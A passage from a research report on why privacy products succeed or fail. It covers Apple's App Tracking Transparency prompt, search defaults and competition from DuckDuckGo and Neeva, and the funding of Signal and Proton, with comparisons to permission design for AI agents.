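These shares count impressions, so a person who spends hours in free games weighs more than one who rarely sees an ad.

Companies that sell measurement tools to app makers also publish rates, which are often much higher or lower. IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* includes Flurry's early counts. IT Brief UK reported AppsFlyer's figures for 2025, and PPC Land (2026) gives Adjust's latest average.

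| Who measured it | When | Base | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flurry | 2021 | Users in the United States | 4% |
| Flurry | 2021 | Users worldwide | 12% |
| Kraft and colleagues | March 2022 | All US ad impressions on Apple devices | 17% |
| Kraft and colleagues | March 2022 | US users who saw the prompt, weighted by impressions | 36% |
| AppsFlyer | 2025 | Users in Germany | 47% |
| AppsFlyer | 2025 | Users in France | just under 51% |
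| Adjust | Early 2026 | Industry average | 38% |

The average opt-in rate in Adjust's data has risen steadily. It was 16% in May 2021 and 25% a year later, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*, and it had reached 35% by early 2025. Adjust thinks better prompts and messages are partly responsible (*ATT opt-in rates*, 2025). Apps can also choose when to ask; a game, for instance, can wait until the player has just reached a new level.

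The share of people who agree when they see the prompt can rise without apps tracking more people. Kraft and colleagues found that where more users refuse all tracking in the settings, a larger share of the rest agree, perhaps because the people who mind most have already stopped apps from asking. AppsFlyer points out that an advertiser can match a user only if that user has allowed tracking both in the app that showed the ad and in the app it advertised. If half of users agreed in each app and the two choices were unrelated, advertisers could match only a quarter of users.

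### An opt-out that almost nobody used

In 2010, the American advertising industry set up AdChoices. A small icon on an ad led to a website where people could opt out of ads based on their browsing. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) studied transactions from an ad exchange in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* and found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from people who had opted out.

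Advertisers lost about one impression in 400 when people had to act to refuse tracking, and more than four in five when apps had to ask first. The default may not explain the whole difference, because the two schemes also differed in other ways.

Opting out through AdChoices took more work than answering Apple's prompt, which takes one tap. Clicking the AdChoices icon does not opt the user out, according to YourAdChoices' *AdChoices FAQ*, which describes the Canadian version. The user still has to find and use the controls behind it. The opt-out also covers only one browser and disappears when the user clears their cookies, according to AdExchanger's *Heading Back Into The Trenches Of Notice And Choice*. People who clear their cookies for privacy therefore cancel their opt-out.

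The icon is also easy to ignore, whereas the prompt blocks the screen until the user answers. Recognising the icon is apparently not the main difficulty. In the Digital Advertising Alliance's *AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey* (2026), 85% of 1,003 American adults said they recognised it, although the alliance runs the scheme and people can easily claim to recognise something in a survey. The name "AdChoices" also sounds harmless, while Apple's prompt asked whether an app could "track" the user.

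Apple's old Limit Ad Tracking setting helps separate the effect of the default from the effect of how easy it is to opt out. Like AdChoices, it left tracking on until the user objected, but a single switch covered the whole phone. Rijo says few users touched it, but Kraft and colleagues found that American users who had switched tracking off accounted for 21% of impressions just before ATT, roughly 90 times the AdChoices rate. iPhone owners may care more about privacy than web users in general, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. A simpler opt-out seems to have greatly increased opting out, even though the default was the same.

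After ATT, the share refusing all tracking in the settings rose to 46%, although the switch still lets apps ask by default. The prompts may have taught people that tracking existed, or just annoyed them. Visibility also had an effect on websites. In *The Impact of Visibility on the Right to Opt-out of Sale*, Siebel and Birrell (2022) studied a Californian law that lets people stop companies from selling their data. When a banner offered the choice, the 54 participants opted out on 18.8% of sites. The study was small, but the rate is again far above 0.23%.

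Most people who refused tracking under ATT did so by pressing a button, not by default. The default mattered mainly because it changed how apps behaved. Apps had no reason to ask about tracking when silence counted as consent. Once it counted as refusal, apps asked 93% of the users they could still ask, in wording that Apple had largely chosen.

### Why defaults hold

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with a default. Changing it takes effort, people may read it as advice from whoever set it, and they come to see it as something they already have and would lose by switching. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option depending on whether it is the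 default. The effects varied widely, and in two studies people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as advice or as the existing state of affairs.

On the same scale, the fall in US tracking from 73% to 18% is an effect of about 1.5, more than twice the average. The comparison is rough, but it also suggests that ATT did more than change the default.

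Both answers to Apple's prompt took one tap, so effort cannot explain why 64% of the people who saw it refused. Implied advice may explain some of the refusals, since the prompt came from the phone's maker, carried a warning symbol of a raised hand, and used the word "track", which has unpleasant associations. Loss aversion could also have contributed, because the prompt presented privacy as something the user already had, like the anonymous gift card.

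### Who paid for the change

Advertisers pay more to reach people they can recognise. In the United States, Kraft and colleagues found that an impression on a trackable device cost 51% more than one on an untrackable device. If an untrackable impression costs 1, the average price changed by

(0.17 × 1.51 + 0.83 × 1) / (0.74 × 1.51 + 0.26 × 1) − 1 ≈ −21%

App publishers therefore lost about a fifth of their advertising revenue from American Apple users, and about 15% on average across the 19 countries. The calculation assumes that ATT left the two prices unchanged. It also depends heavily on the 51% figure. Kraft and colleagues review earlier studies of web cookies, which estimate revenue losses of 4% to 52% when advertisers cannot track a user.

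Meta, which owns Facebook, expected to lose about $10 billion in advertising revenue in the following year, and app developers told Britain's competition authority that they had lost 25% to 30% or more. Both figures, which PPC Land repeats in its account of a study by the economist Reinhold Kesler, are the companies' own estimates, and the companies had reason to want ATT reversed. Advertisers also suffered. *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024) compares Facebook ads aimed at likely buyers, which rely on data from outside Facebook, with ads aimed at people likely to click. The click rate on the first kind fell by 37.1% relative to the second. A small online shop that finds its customers this way would have to buy more ads to make the same sales.

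The supply of apps largely held up despite these losses. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) compared Apple's store with Google's over 18 months. Fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store at first, but numbers recovered within weeks. Apps used slightly fewer advertising tools and slightly more payment tools, and users rated them about as highly as before. The researchers could not see developers' profits, so some apps may have survived on less money.

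Users also did not start paying for apps in place of advertising. Kesler followed more than 580,000 Apple apps and found that ATT raised the share charging an upfront price by only 0.07 percentage points. Developers seem to have put more effort into collecting data themselves after Apple restricted tracking. Among apps that survived until 2025, the share disclosing that they collected data linked to a user's identity rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. Better disclosure probably accounts for part of this increase, because most apps had no privacy label in 2021. But apps launched after ATT were also more likely than older ones to collect such data, especially names and email addresses.

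ATT may have given consumers some protection from fraud as well as a sense of privacy. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, a 2023 working paper, Bian, Pagel and colleagues found that after ATT took effect, complaints about financial fraud fell in American areas with more iPhone users. Comparisons between areas can mislead, but if the effect is real, few people would have thought of this benefit when they answered the prompt.

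### Apple's own advertising

Apple also sells ads in its App Store, News and Stocks apps. Until September 2021, it did not ask permission to personalise them. It has since used a separate prompt. Apple argues that ATT need not apply because its ads use only data from its own services and never the advertising identifier.

Apple's rivals object that it wrote a strict rule for them and a mild one for itself. The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took a similar preliminary view that the ATT prompt steered users towards refusing, while Apple's own prompt steered them towards agreeing. Other developers had to ask about "tracking", while Apple asked about "personalised advertising". *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), a round-up of comment on the case, quotes the blogger Nick Heer's observation that refusal was the top button in the ATT prompt and the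 bottom one in Apple's. Apple also often takes a commission on in-app payments but generally gets no share of apps' advertising revenue, so it could have profited if apps had switched from ads to payments, although Kesler's results suggest that few did.

France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, finding that the system was needlessly complicated and put smaller publishers at a disadvantage. Italy fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 because developers had to ask users for consent twice, once under data protection law and once under Apple's rules. Germany closed its case in August 2026 without fining Apple or finding that it had broken the law. Instead, Apple made seven-year commitments to remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and to give app publishers up to 4,000 characters, rather than a sentence or two, to explain why they want the data.

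Apple told developers in September 2026 that the new prompt will be the only one in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania from version 27.2 of its phone software. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) adds that developers elsewhere in the European Union may choose the new prompt, that the second button will now read "Reject", and that apps throughout the EU will be able to ask again after a year.

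Apple rejects the German authority's assessment. It maintains that the existing prompt is clear and effective, and that the German data protection authorities agree, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. Those authorities support ATT but don't consider it legally necessary. Apple also says the changes allow it to keep offering ATT in Europe. It had warned in 2025 that lobbying might force it to withdraw ATT there, according to MacRumors' *Germany Considering Apple's App Tracking Transparency Changes* (2025).

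The settlement has critics on both sides. ZAW (2026), the German advertising industry's association, sees grounds for damages claims against Apple. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argues that the authority has forced Apple to adopt a manipulative design that protects users less. Andreas Mundt, who heads the authority, says its aim is a free and informed decision, not more consent. Tracking will still be off until the user agrees, so the new prompt will test how much Apple's wording mattered. If agreement jumps in the five countries and not elsewhere, the wording probably had a large effect on how many users agreed.

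### When refusing costs something

The buyer's condition helps explain why so many people refused. Apps could not withhold features, so V was close to zero. Refusing took no more effort than agreeing, and app prices barely moved, so f and Δp were also close to zero. Anyone who disliked tracking even slightly had reason to refuse, including people who would never have paid a euro to avoid it. The DVD shoppers, who showed no preference for privacy at equal prices, saw no prompt that plainly stated what they were giving up.

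Apple's prompt thus reduced tracking in a way that individual purchases had not. People who wanted less tracking could have used AdChoices or the old switch, but most did not. Within a year of Apple's change, more than 80% of American ad impressions on its devices were untrackable. A company that controls the settings through which agents reach mail, files and payments would have similar power. Search-engine defaults and Apple's limits on which programs can read a Mac's disk are other examples of this power.

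Refusing an agent access differs from refusing tracking because the agent then does less. Approval rates give an idea of how much this matters. Users of a coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, according to the vendor figure cited earlier, while only 36% of people who saw Apple's prompt agreed. Both kinds of prompt take one press to answer, but a programmer who refuses holds up work they have just asked for. The comparison is imperfect because coding agents may ask many times a day, which breeds a habit of approving, while each app could ask about tracking only once. Still, a platform that simply copied Apple's prompt for agents should expect most people to say yes.

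Part of Apple's approach could carry over. No rule can let an agent send email without permission to send it, but a platform could require the agent to keep drafting messages for a user who refuses that permission. It could also stop an agent from demanding access to a whole drive in order to read one file. A user who refused access would then lose only the tasks that need it. In the invented example from the start of this report, the low-access agent cost its buyer $6 in lost tasks and $2 in effort, against $6 of safety that the buyer noticed. If half of the lost tasks were lost only because the seller bundled permissions, such a rule would cut the total cost to $5, and the buyer would choose low access.

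The timing of requests would be harder to control. Game makers learned to ask for tracking when a player was in a good mood, and an agent can ask in the middle of a task, when the user most wants it to continue. An agent that starts with little access could gain a lot through a series of reasonable requests. The platform would need to make approvals expire, or the default would keep access low only at the start.

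The company in control must also want to limit access. Restricting other companies' tracking cost Apple little, since it did not share their advertising revenue. A phone or software maker that sells its own broad-access agent would restrict its own product if it limited all agents, and would invite the complaints Apple has faced if it limited only its rivals' agents. The German case leaves room for limits that apply equally to all companies, since Mundt said that Apple may protect users beyond the legal minimum as long as its rules do not favor its own services over competitors'.

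## DuckDuckGo and Neeva against Google's default

Apple could change what iPhone owners shared because it controlled the iPhone. A company that sells privacy without controlling a device has to persuade people to change a setting themselves. Two American search engines, DuckDuckGo and Neeva, tried to draw users away from Google this way. Google handles about nine in ten searches worldwide. DuckDuckGo has lasted since 2008, while Neeva closed after four years.

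### A free search engine with a small share

DuckDuckGo works much like Google but does not track people's searches. It is free and makes money from ads matched to the words in a query, so someone who searches for "running shoes" may see an ad for them. These ads have value even without a profile of the user, because advertisers can tell from the query what the person wants. Know Your Mobile's *DuckDuckGo Stats* puts the company's revenue at over $100 million a year.

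The company also avoids most of the cost of indexing the web by getting most of its ordinary links from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Most of its ads come through Microsoft's advertising network. A small firm can therefore offer results close to those of a much larger one, but it depends on the terms it gets from Microsoft, a much larger competitor.

DuckDuckGo's yearly searches rose from 15 billion in 2019 to 35 billion in 2021, according to Backlinko, and then almost stopped growing. Its *Press Center* now lists 3 billion a month, or 36 billion a year. In February 2026, it had 1.84% of the American market, according to WebFX, and 0.76% worldwide, according to Expanded Ramblings.

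The true share may be higher. The American figure comes from StatCounter, which uses trackers on websites to count visits. DuckDuckGo complained to Britain's competition regulator that privacy browsers and extensions block those trackers, so StatCounter misses many of the people most likely to use a private search engine. DuckDuckGo would benefit from a higher figure, but its objection is reasonable.

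### A search engine without advertisements

Sridhar Ramaswamy and Vivek Raghunathan, who had worked on search and search advertising for over a decade, founded Neeva, a private, ad-free search engine, in 2019. According to The Newsmen's *Google challenger Neeva search engine shuts down*, it began in the United States as a subscription-only service at about $5 a month and later added a free version. Neeva expanded into Europe and added AI-written answers, but shut down its consumer search engine on 2 June 2023.

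In their closing post, Neeva's founders wrote that persuading people to pay was easier than getting them to try a new search engine. They blamed the steps needed to change a default and the fact that many people don't know the difference between a search engine and a browser. They also mentioned the economic climate. In a tweet quoted by Mezha.Media, Ramaswamy added that the decision took into account the company's progress, the available funding and a "vastly changed search environment".

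Neeva's founders have reason to prefer this explanation to the possibility that few people wanted their product. They also had another use for their staff. SiliconANGLE's *Google search competitor Neeva shuts down to focus on enterprise* (2023) says that reports of sale talks with the data companies Snowflake and Databricks had emerged three days before the announcement. Neeva's closure therefore shows that consumer search was a worse prospect than the alternatives, but not that nobody would pay for it.

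Neeva had a team of fewer than 50 people. If 50 employees cost a hypothetical $250,000 each per year, the company would have needed about 208,000 subscribers paying $5 a month to cover wages, before it paid for any computers.

DuckDuckGo earns much less per person. Its revenue divided by its searches comes to about 0.28 cents per search, so someone who makes 11 searches a day brings in roughly 92 cents a month. But that person never has to pay. DuckDuckGo could gain users slowly over 15 years, while Neeva had to find people who would both switch and pay before its investors lost patience.

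### What Google pays to be the default

Google has paid Apple, Samsung, the browser maker Mozilla and others a total of $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on their products. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure from the American antitrust case. It is about 260 times DuckDuckGo's reported revenue, so a small rival cannot outbid Google for the same position.

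In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through exclusive distribution agreements. In his September 2025 remedies ruling, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but prohibited exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google must also share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors at marginal cost, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard.

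Judge Mehta did not ban the payments. Kimmelman, who criticises the decision, says Mehta was concerned that a ban would give Google windfall profits, harm the companies it pays, and cause disruption for consumers. The windfall concern makes sense if most people would choose Google anyway, because Google would then keep much of its traffic and save $26 billion.

Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision allowing Google to share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In a brief quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google contends that it won by competing on the merits.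 The parties asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026.

The payments are evidence that Google thinks defaults are valuable, but they don't show why. People might stay with a default because switching is a nuisance, because they never think about it, or because they believe the alternatives are worse, and a rival needs a different strategy in each case.

### Paying people to try a rival

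Allcott and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. In March and April 2024, they recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, and 1,461 people kept it for the full two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start.

The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. A control group learned how to change its bookmarks, a task unrelated to search. An "active choice" group had to choose a default search engine and got instructions for setting it. The researchers offered members of a third group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, after which they made an active choice. They offered members of the last group $10 to use Bing for two days and didn't remind them to switch back afterward.

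| What happened to the Google users | Bing's share while payments lasted | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | No payment | About 1% |
| Had to choose a default | No payment | 2.5% |
| Offered money for two weeks, then had to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Offered $10 for two days, then left alone | 73% | About 40% |

Only 1.2% of the Google users who had to choose a default switched to Bing. These users were paying attention and had help with the settings, so the rest stayed because they thought Google was better, not because they forgot to switch or found it inconvenient.

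Yet many participants did not think Google was much better than Bing. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks gave it a 31% share, and $10 raised that to 64%. At $25, about a quarter of searches still went to Google, so some people strongly prefer it. The participants came from a survey panel whose members are used to doing small tasks for money, so $1 may have swayed them more than it would other people.

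Of the people who switched to Bing for two weeks in return for payment, 33% kept it when they later had a free choice. In a follow-up survey of those who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Before trying Bing, Google users had expected its links to be almost as poor as they became when the researchers reversed the order of the results on each page.

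The group that was left alone had been paid for only two days, but it used Bing more at the end than the group that had to choose again, which shows the effect of inattention. When the researchers asked people in this group why they still used Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it.

### How beliefs and inattention combine

Allcott and colleagues put these explanations into a model of the share of people who end up using a search engine that is not their default. With the letters changed, it is

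m = (1 − φ) · F(B − k(1 − δ))

Here m is the alternative's share, and φ is the fraction of people who never think about the choice. B is how much better people believe the alternative is, and is negative if they think it is worse. k is the one-off cost of switching, and δ is the weight people give to the next two weeks relative to the present two. Multiplying k by 1 − δ spreads the cost over the time they will use the new search engine. F turns the result into the share of attentive people whose personal tastes favour the alternative.

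The researchers estimate that the switching cost, k, is close to zero and that φ is 34%. Google users underrate Bing (their B is too low) because they have never learned how good it is. Making the settings easier to change therefore does little, since k is already small. The default protects Google mainly by keeping most people from trying another search engine.

The same model predicts how different remedies would work on desktop computers in the United States. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs together would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. A choice screen in Chrome, which asks people to pick a search engine when they first install the browser, would raise it by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but it would cost the average consumer $73 a year because many people who strongly prefer Google would end up using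 Bing.

A delayed choice screen would avoid most of that loss. Browsers would start with Bing and ask people to choose after they had used it for a while. Google's share would fall by 15 points, and consumers would be about as well off as before. Giving Bing Google's data would do far less. The researchers estimate that it would raise the click rate on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they regard this part of their work as more speculative. If they are right, the data-sharing order in the American case will help rivals less than its supporters hope.

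### What choice screens did in practice

Real choice screens have had similarly modest effects in Europe. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, found that changes to default settings cut Google's share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey. They attribute the difference partly to how many users each measure covered and to local markets. Russia, for instance, already had a strong and familiar domestic search engine, Yandex.

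The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology platforms, introduced a broader choice screen in March 2024. The new screen lists up to 12 search engines and also covers Chrome on iPhones and desktop computers. In countries where DuckDuckGo is about as well known as in Britain, the company says Android users chose it about 40% more often than on the older screen. But that increase was from a small base, and DuckDuckGo itself says Google has largely kept its share.

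DuckDuckGo blames poor design. Google showed the screen slowly and only once per device, and DuckDuckGo counts at least a dozen steps to change the default later on an Android phone. On desktop computers, Chrome asks people who install DuckDuckGo's extension whether they want to change back to Google, and DuckDuckGo says about half eventually do. In October 2026 it also objected to a Google search bar that appeared on the home screens of updated Samsung phones, even for people who used another search engine. Users can remove the bar (Belfiore, 2026, *DuckDuckGo pointe les dark pattern de Google sur Samsung One UI*).

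Britain may soon provide another test. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Consultation* (2026), published in January, proposed showing a choice screen every year and letting people test a search engine before settling on it. A revised plan in September replaced the compulsory yearly screen with a notification that people can skip, and opened the list to some AI assistants. If more than 12 providers qualify, the five most popular get places and the other seven places are filled at random.

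DuckDuckGo's main complaint is that the UK choice screen plan favours large companies. With 25 qualifying providers, each of the 20 outside the top five would appear on 35% (7/20) of screens. The plan would also miss about 30 million Android phones already in use, according to *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out* (Rijo, 2026). A final decision is due by the end of 2026.

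The think tank ICLE opposes repeated screens. It argues that past ones had modest, short-lived effects, and that new ones would waste the time of millions of people with settled preferences. The CMA replies that even a little switching can be worthwhile. It estimates that 30,000 to 50,000 extra switches a year would cover the cost of extending the screen to Chrome on iPhones and desktops. For that estimate, it assumes that getting a search engine they prefer is worth about £149 a year to each person who switches, which seems high for people who had not bothered to look for one.

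### Weak demand or Google's position?

In the model by Allcott and colleagues, removing every obstacle to choice multiplied Bing's share by about 2.2. The same multiple would raise DuckDuckGo's share of the American market from 1.84% to about 4%. This is a crude estimate of how much Google's position reduces DuckDuckGo's share.

The true figure could be higher. Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, so part of its share comes from people who never chose it. When the experiment required Bing users to choose, 14% switched to Google. DuckDuckGo has few users who didn't choose it, and probably more people who have never tried it. But the figure could also be lower, because Bing offers rewards that users can exchange for Microsoft products, while DuckDuckGo's main attraction is a benefit that users cannot see.

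Google's position may therefore have deprived DuckDuckGo of half or more of its potential users. But the evidence suggests that most people would still choose Google in a fair contest. Before the experiment, 61% of Google users rated it a lot better than Bing.

The participants' privacy ratings are also discouraging for anyone who hopes to sell privacy. Google users rated Google as more private than Bing, but after two weeks of using Bing, their ratings moved substantially towards Bing. Two weeks of searching teaches people almost nothing about what a company does with data, so they seem to credit familiar products with qualities they can't check. This helps whichever company they already use.

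### What the two companies' fates suggest

DuckDuckGo's survival suggests that a privacy product can last in a niche market if it gives up little usefulness and has a cheap source of revenue. In the buyer's condition, V is small because a search engine can answer most queries without identifying the user, and Δp is zero because DuckDuckGo and Google are both free. Even a little protection can then be enough to win some users, provided they notice it.

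Neeva is an imperfect test of this idea. Like DuckDuckGo, it sacrificed little usefulness, but it had a different source of revenue, so its closure seems to fit. But its founders said that getting users to pay was easier than attracting them. Neeva was also younger than DuckDuckGo, built more of its own technology, and ran short of time just as investors became cautious. Cheap revenue probably mattered mainly because it determined how long each company could wait for users.

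The evidence is much stronger that being able to switch does not make people switch. Only about one person in a hundred switched in the experiment, and about the same share did with the European screens. Yet most Americans who saw Apple's tracking prompt refused tracking. They gave up almost nothing by refusing, whereas Google users expected worse results if they switched. A prompt works when people already like the alternative. Otherwise they need a reason to try it, and $1 was enough for many.

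A low-access agent faces the same problem with buyers' beliefs. V in the buyer's condition is the usefulness that buyers expect to lose, and people who have only used a broad-access agent may overestimate it. A phone maker or employer could correct this by starting people on the low-access agent and asking them to choose after two weeks. The trial would do less to correct their view of the risk. People can judge search results within days, but most will not have an accident with a broad-access agent in two weeks, so they will not learn what the low-access agent would have prevented.

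### Where agents differ

Charging for an agent should be easier than charging for search, because many people already pay monthly for an AI assistant, whereas Neeva asked people to pay for something they had always had for free. A seller of low-access agents can therefore earn money without advertising, though it still has to compete with free agents. It could also sell ads matched to the task. An agent looking for a hotel could show a hotel's ad without reading the user's email, but the seller would then have a reason to steer bookings towards the advertiser.

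DuckDuckGo's reliance on Microsoft may be a closer parallel. A small seller will probably rent its language model from a large AI company, as DuckDuckGo rents search results. This saves it the cost of building a model, but its supplier may also sell a broad-access agent and could raise the price or keep the best models for itself.

Switching costs were negligible for search but may become large for agents. After a year, an agent may know its user's preferred airlines, family birthdays and way of writing to clients. Suppose that teaching all this to a new agent takes $60 worth of effort, or $5 a month over a year. In the invented example from the start of this report, better engineering cut the monthly cost of choosing low access to $4, while the buyer noticed $6 worth of added safety. The extra $5 would raise that cost to $9, and the buyer would stay with the broad-access agent.

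Memory would also skew a trial, because the new agent would start with no knowledge of the user and look worse than it is. Rules on moving data could help. In June 2026, Britain required Google to provide free tools that let people transfer their search data to other companies, according to the CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026). A similar rule for agents would let users bring their preferences with them. It would have to let them choose what to transfer, because copying everything would give the new agent data it was designed not to hold.

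A low-access agent that keeps little memory is also easy to leave. That is good for its users, but its seller would have to keep it worth choosing every month, while a broad-access agent could keep some customers simply because it already has their information.

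## How Signal and Proton survived, and their successors in AI

DuckDuckGo can match an ad to a search because it sees the query. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages cannot target ads this way, so it needs another source of income. Signal, a free messaging app, relies on donations and a large loan from one of its founders. Proton, a Swiss company best known for private email, sells subscriptions.

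Signal and Proton both rely on end-to-end encryption. The sender's device scrambles a message, and only the recipient's device holds the key that unscrambles it. The company in between, and anyone who breaks into its servers, gets only the scrambled version.

Signal therefore has little to hand over. In October 2026, an American grand jury subpoena named four phone numbers. Only one had an account, and Signal supplied the time the user created it and the date it last connected, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (anoni.net, 2026). The article also reports that Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove encryption properties of the code behind Signal's one-to-one chats, though not its group chats or servers. Few users could check that code themselves, so outside proofs like these ease the hidden-quality problem.

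### A nonprofit with one patient lender

Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, and WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton set up the nonprofit Signal Foundation in 2018, almost entirely with borrowed money. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation* list $105.0 million of liabilities at the end of 2018, against $100.5 million of assets and no donations. Liabilities fell to $38.3 million in 2019, but assets fell by only $23 million. Repayment cannot explain the whole drop in liabilities, so someone must have forgiven or revalued part of the debt.

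By the end of 2024, Signal owed its officers or directors $33.8 million, according to Siviq, which publishes nonprofits' filings. The debt had grown by $876,064 during the year, exactly the interest that Signal recorded. Signal apparently added the interest to the loan instead of paying it in cash, an arrangement few banks would accept.

In *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* (2023), Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, and her colleague Joshua Lund reported that infrastructure cost about $14 million a year as of November 2023. The largest item was $6 million for the texts and calls that verify new users' phone numbers. About 50 employees cost another $19 million.

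Some of this money buys privacy that users never notice. Signal lets people find their friends without revealing their address books to the company. It matches contacts using confidential computing, which runs software in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. At its peak this took nearly 600 servers and more than $2 million a year, until better algorithms and hardware cut the number of servers to about 10. Signal also had to invent its own method for encrypting profile pictures. Whittaker and Lund say that one engineer could otherwise have added profile pictures in a weekend. In the buyer's condition, V stays close to zero because the seller pays for the protection.

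Whittaker and Lund expected Signal to need about $50 million a year by 2025. It spent $38.0 million in 2024 and took in $29.4 million, of which $21.8 million came from donations and $6.4 million from licensing fees. If it kept losing money at that rate, its cash and investments of about $27 million would last roughly three years. But those reserves fell by only $3.8 million in 2024, partly because some recorded costs were not cash payments.

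### The rush from WhatsApp

In January 2021, WhatsApp asked users to accept new terms on sharing data with its owner, Facebook. Many people feared that Facebook would read their chats, although the encryption of personal messages had not changed. Fortune (2021) reported that Signal's monthly downloads rose from about 1.2 million a year earlier to nearly 30 million by late January. Even then, Signal had only 13 million daily users, while WhatsApp had hundreds of millions.

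Signal later lost a large part of the daily users it had gained, according to Statista's *Number of Signal app downloads worldwide*. A messenger is useful only for reaching people who also have it, so V is high for anyone whose friends stay on WhatsApp. Installing Signal didn't require deleting WhatsApp, so people could easily try Signal and then neglect it. Appfigures' *WhatsApp's Multi-Year Download Decline Finally Stopped* (2023) estimates that WhatsApp may have missed out on as many as 50 million new users before downloads of the competing apps returned to normal.

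The table sets Signal's tax filings beside Appfigures' estimates of its downloads, as Backlinko gives them.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $17.6 million | $13.5 million | 8.3 million |
| 2020 | $13.7 million | $21.3 million | 13.4 million |
| 2021 | $9.9 million | $33.1 million | 65.7 million |
| 2022 | $23.4 million | $30.5 million | 27.4 million |
| 2023 | $22.7 million | $35.8 million | 25.8 million |
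| 2024 | $21.8 million | $38.0 million | 27.3 million |

In the year of the rush, downloads rose almost fivefold, donations fell by more than a quarter, and Signal lost $20.4 million. It could absorb the loss because it still had reserves, mostly from its founding loan. An app funded only by small donations might not have survived a similar surge in downloads. From 2020 to 2024, donations covered 58% of Signal's spending.

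The rush still seems to have left Signal larger. Its downloads since 2021 have been about twice their 2020 level, and Backlinko puts its monthly users at 70 to 100 million, up from about 20 million in December 2020. Private messengers' downloads and users fell slightly on average in 2025, but Lee, an analyst at the data firm Sensor Tower, describes Signal as a possible outlier. Signal remains much smaller than WhatsApp, which has more than three billion users.

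### Encryption that nobody had to choose

Signal's largest effect on privacy came through its rival WhatsApp, which in 2016 finished building Signal's encryption method into its own app and turned it on for everyone. Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes Marlinspike, who worked on the project, as saying that it brought encryption by default to billions of people. For every person who uses Signal, 30 or 40 now have its encryption through WhatsApp. They kept their contacts, paid nothing, and didn't even have to press a button, as Apple's tracking prompt required. Most of them probably never thought about the encryption.

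Signal offers some protections that WhatsApp doesn't. For instance, Signal can't see its users' profile names and photos, which other messengers can easily see, according to Whittaker and Lund. They believe strong encryption has spread slowly among commercial products because companies can't make money from data they can't read. WhatsApp is a large exception, perhaps because its owner had plenty of other data to sell ads with.

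Large firms can also drop privacy protections they have adopted. Meta, Facebook's parent company, decided to end support for end-to-end encrypted direct messages on Instagram on 8 May 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*). People who wanted to keep the protection would have to persuade their friends to move to another service.

### Proton's subscribers and the Blackphone's missing buyers

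Scientists who had met at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, launched Proton's email service in 2014. The company also sells file storage and other services, and says people have opened more than 100 million accounts. It does not publish how many of them are paid. If, hypothetically, 2% of them brought in $5 a month each, Proton would take in $120 million a year, about three times what Signal spends. Since 2024 Proton's main shareholder has been the nonprofit Proton Foundation, which makes it harder for a buyer to take over the company and start selling users' data.

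Email suits this business better than messaging does. A Proton customer can write to any email address, so one person can switch without waiting for anyone else. But this openness weakens protection, because a message from a Gmail user reaches Proton in readable form. Proton then encrypts it so that only the account holder can open it.

Charging money also creates records. Readers of the security blog Schneier (2026) discussed a case in which Proton gave information about a user to the police. Proton could not supply message contents, but a card payment can identify a customer, and one reader advised people who need anonymity to pay in cash or cryptocurrency. A seller of low-access agents would face the same problem, since subscription payments would identify its users even if it knew nothing else about them.

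Other privacy products found too few buyers. Silent Circle, an American encryption company, launched the Blackphone in 2014 with the Spanish phone maker Geeksphone. The phone cost $629 and ran a hardened version of Android. A second model followed in 2015 at $799. In 2016, court papers from a dispute between the two companies showed that sales had fallen far short of forecasts.

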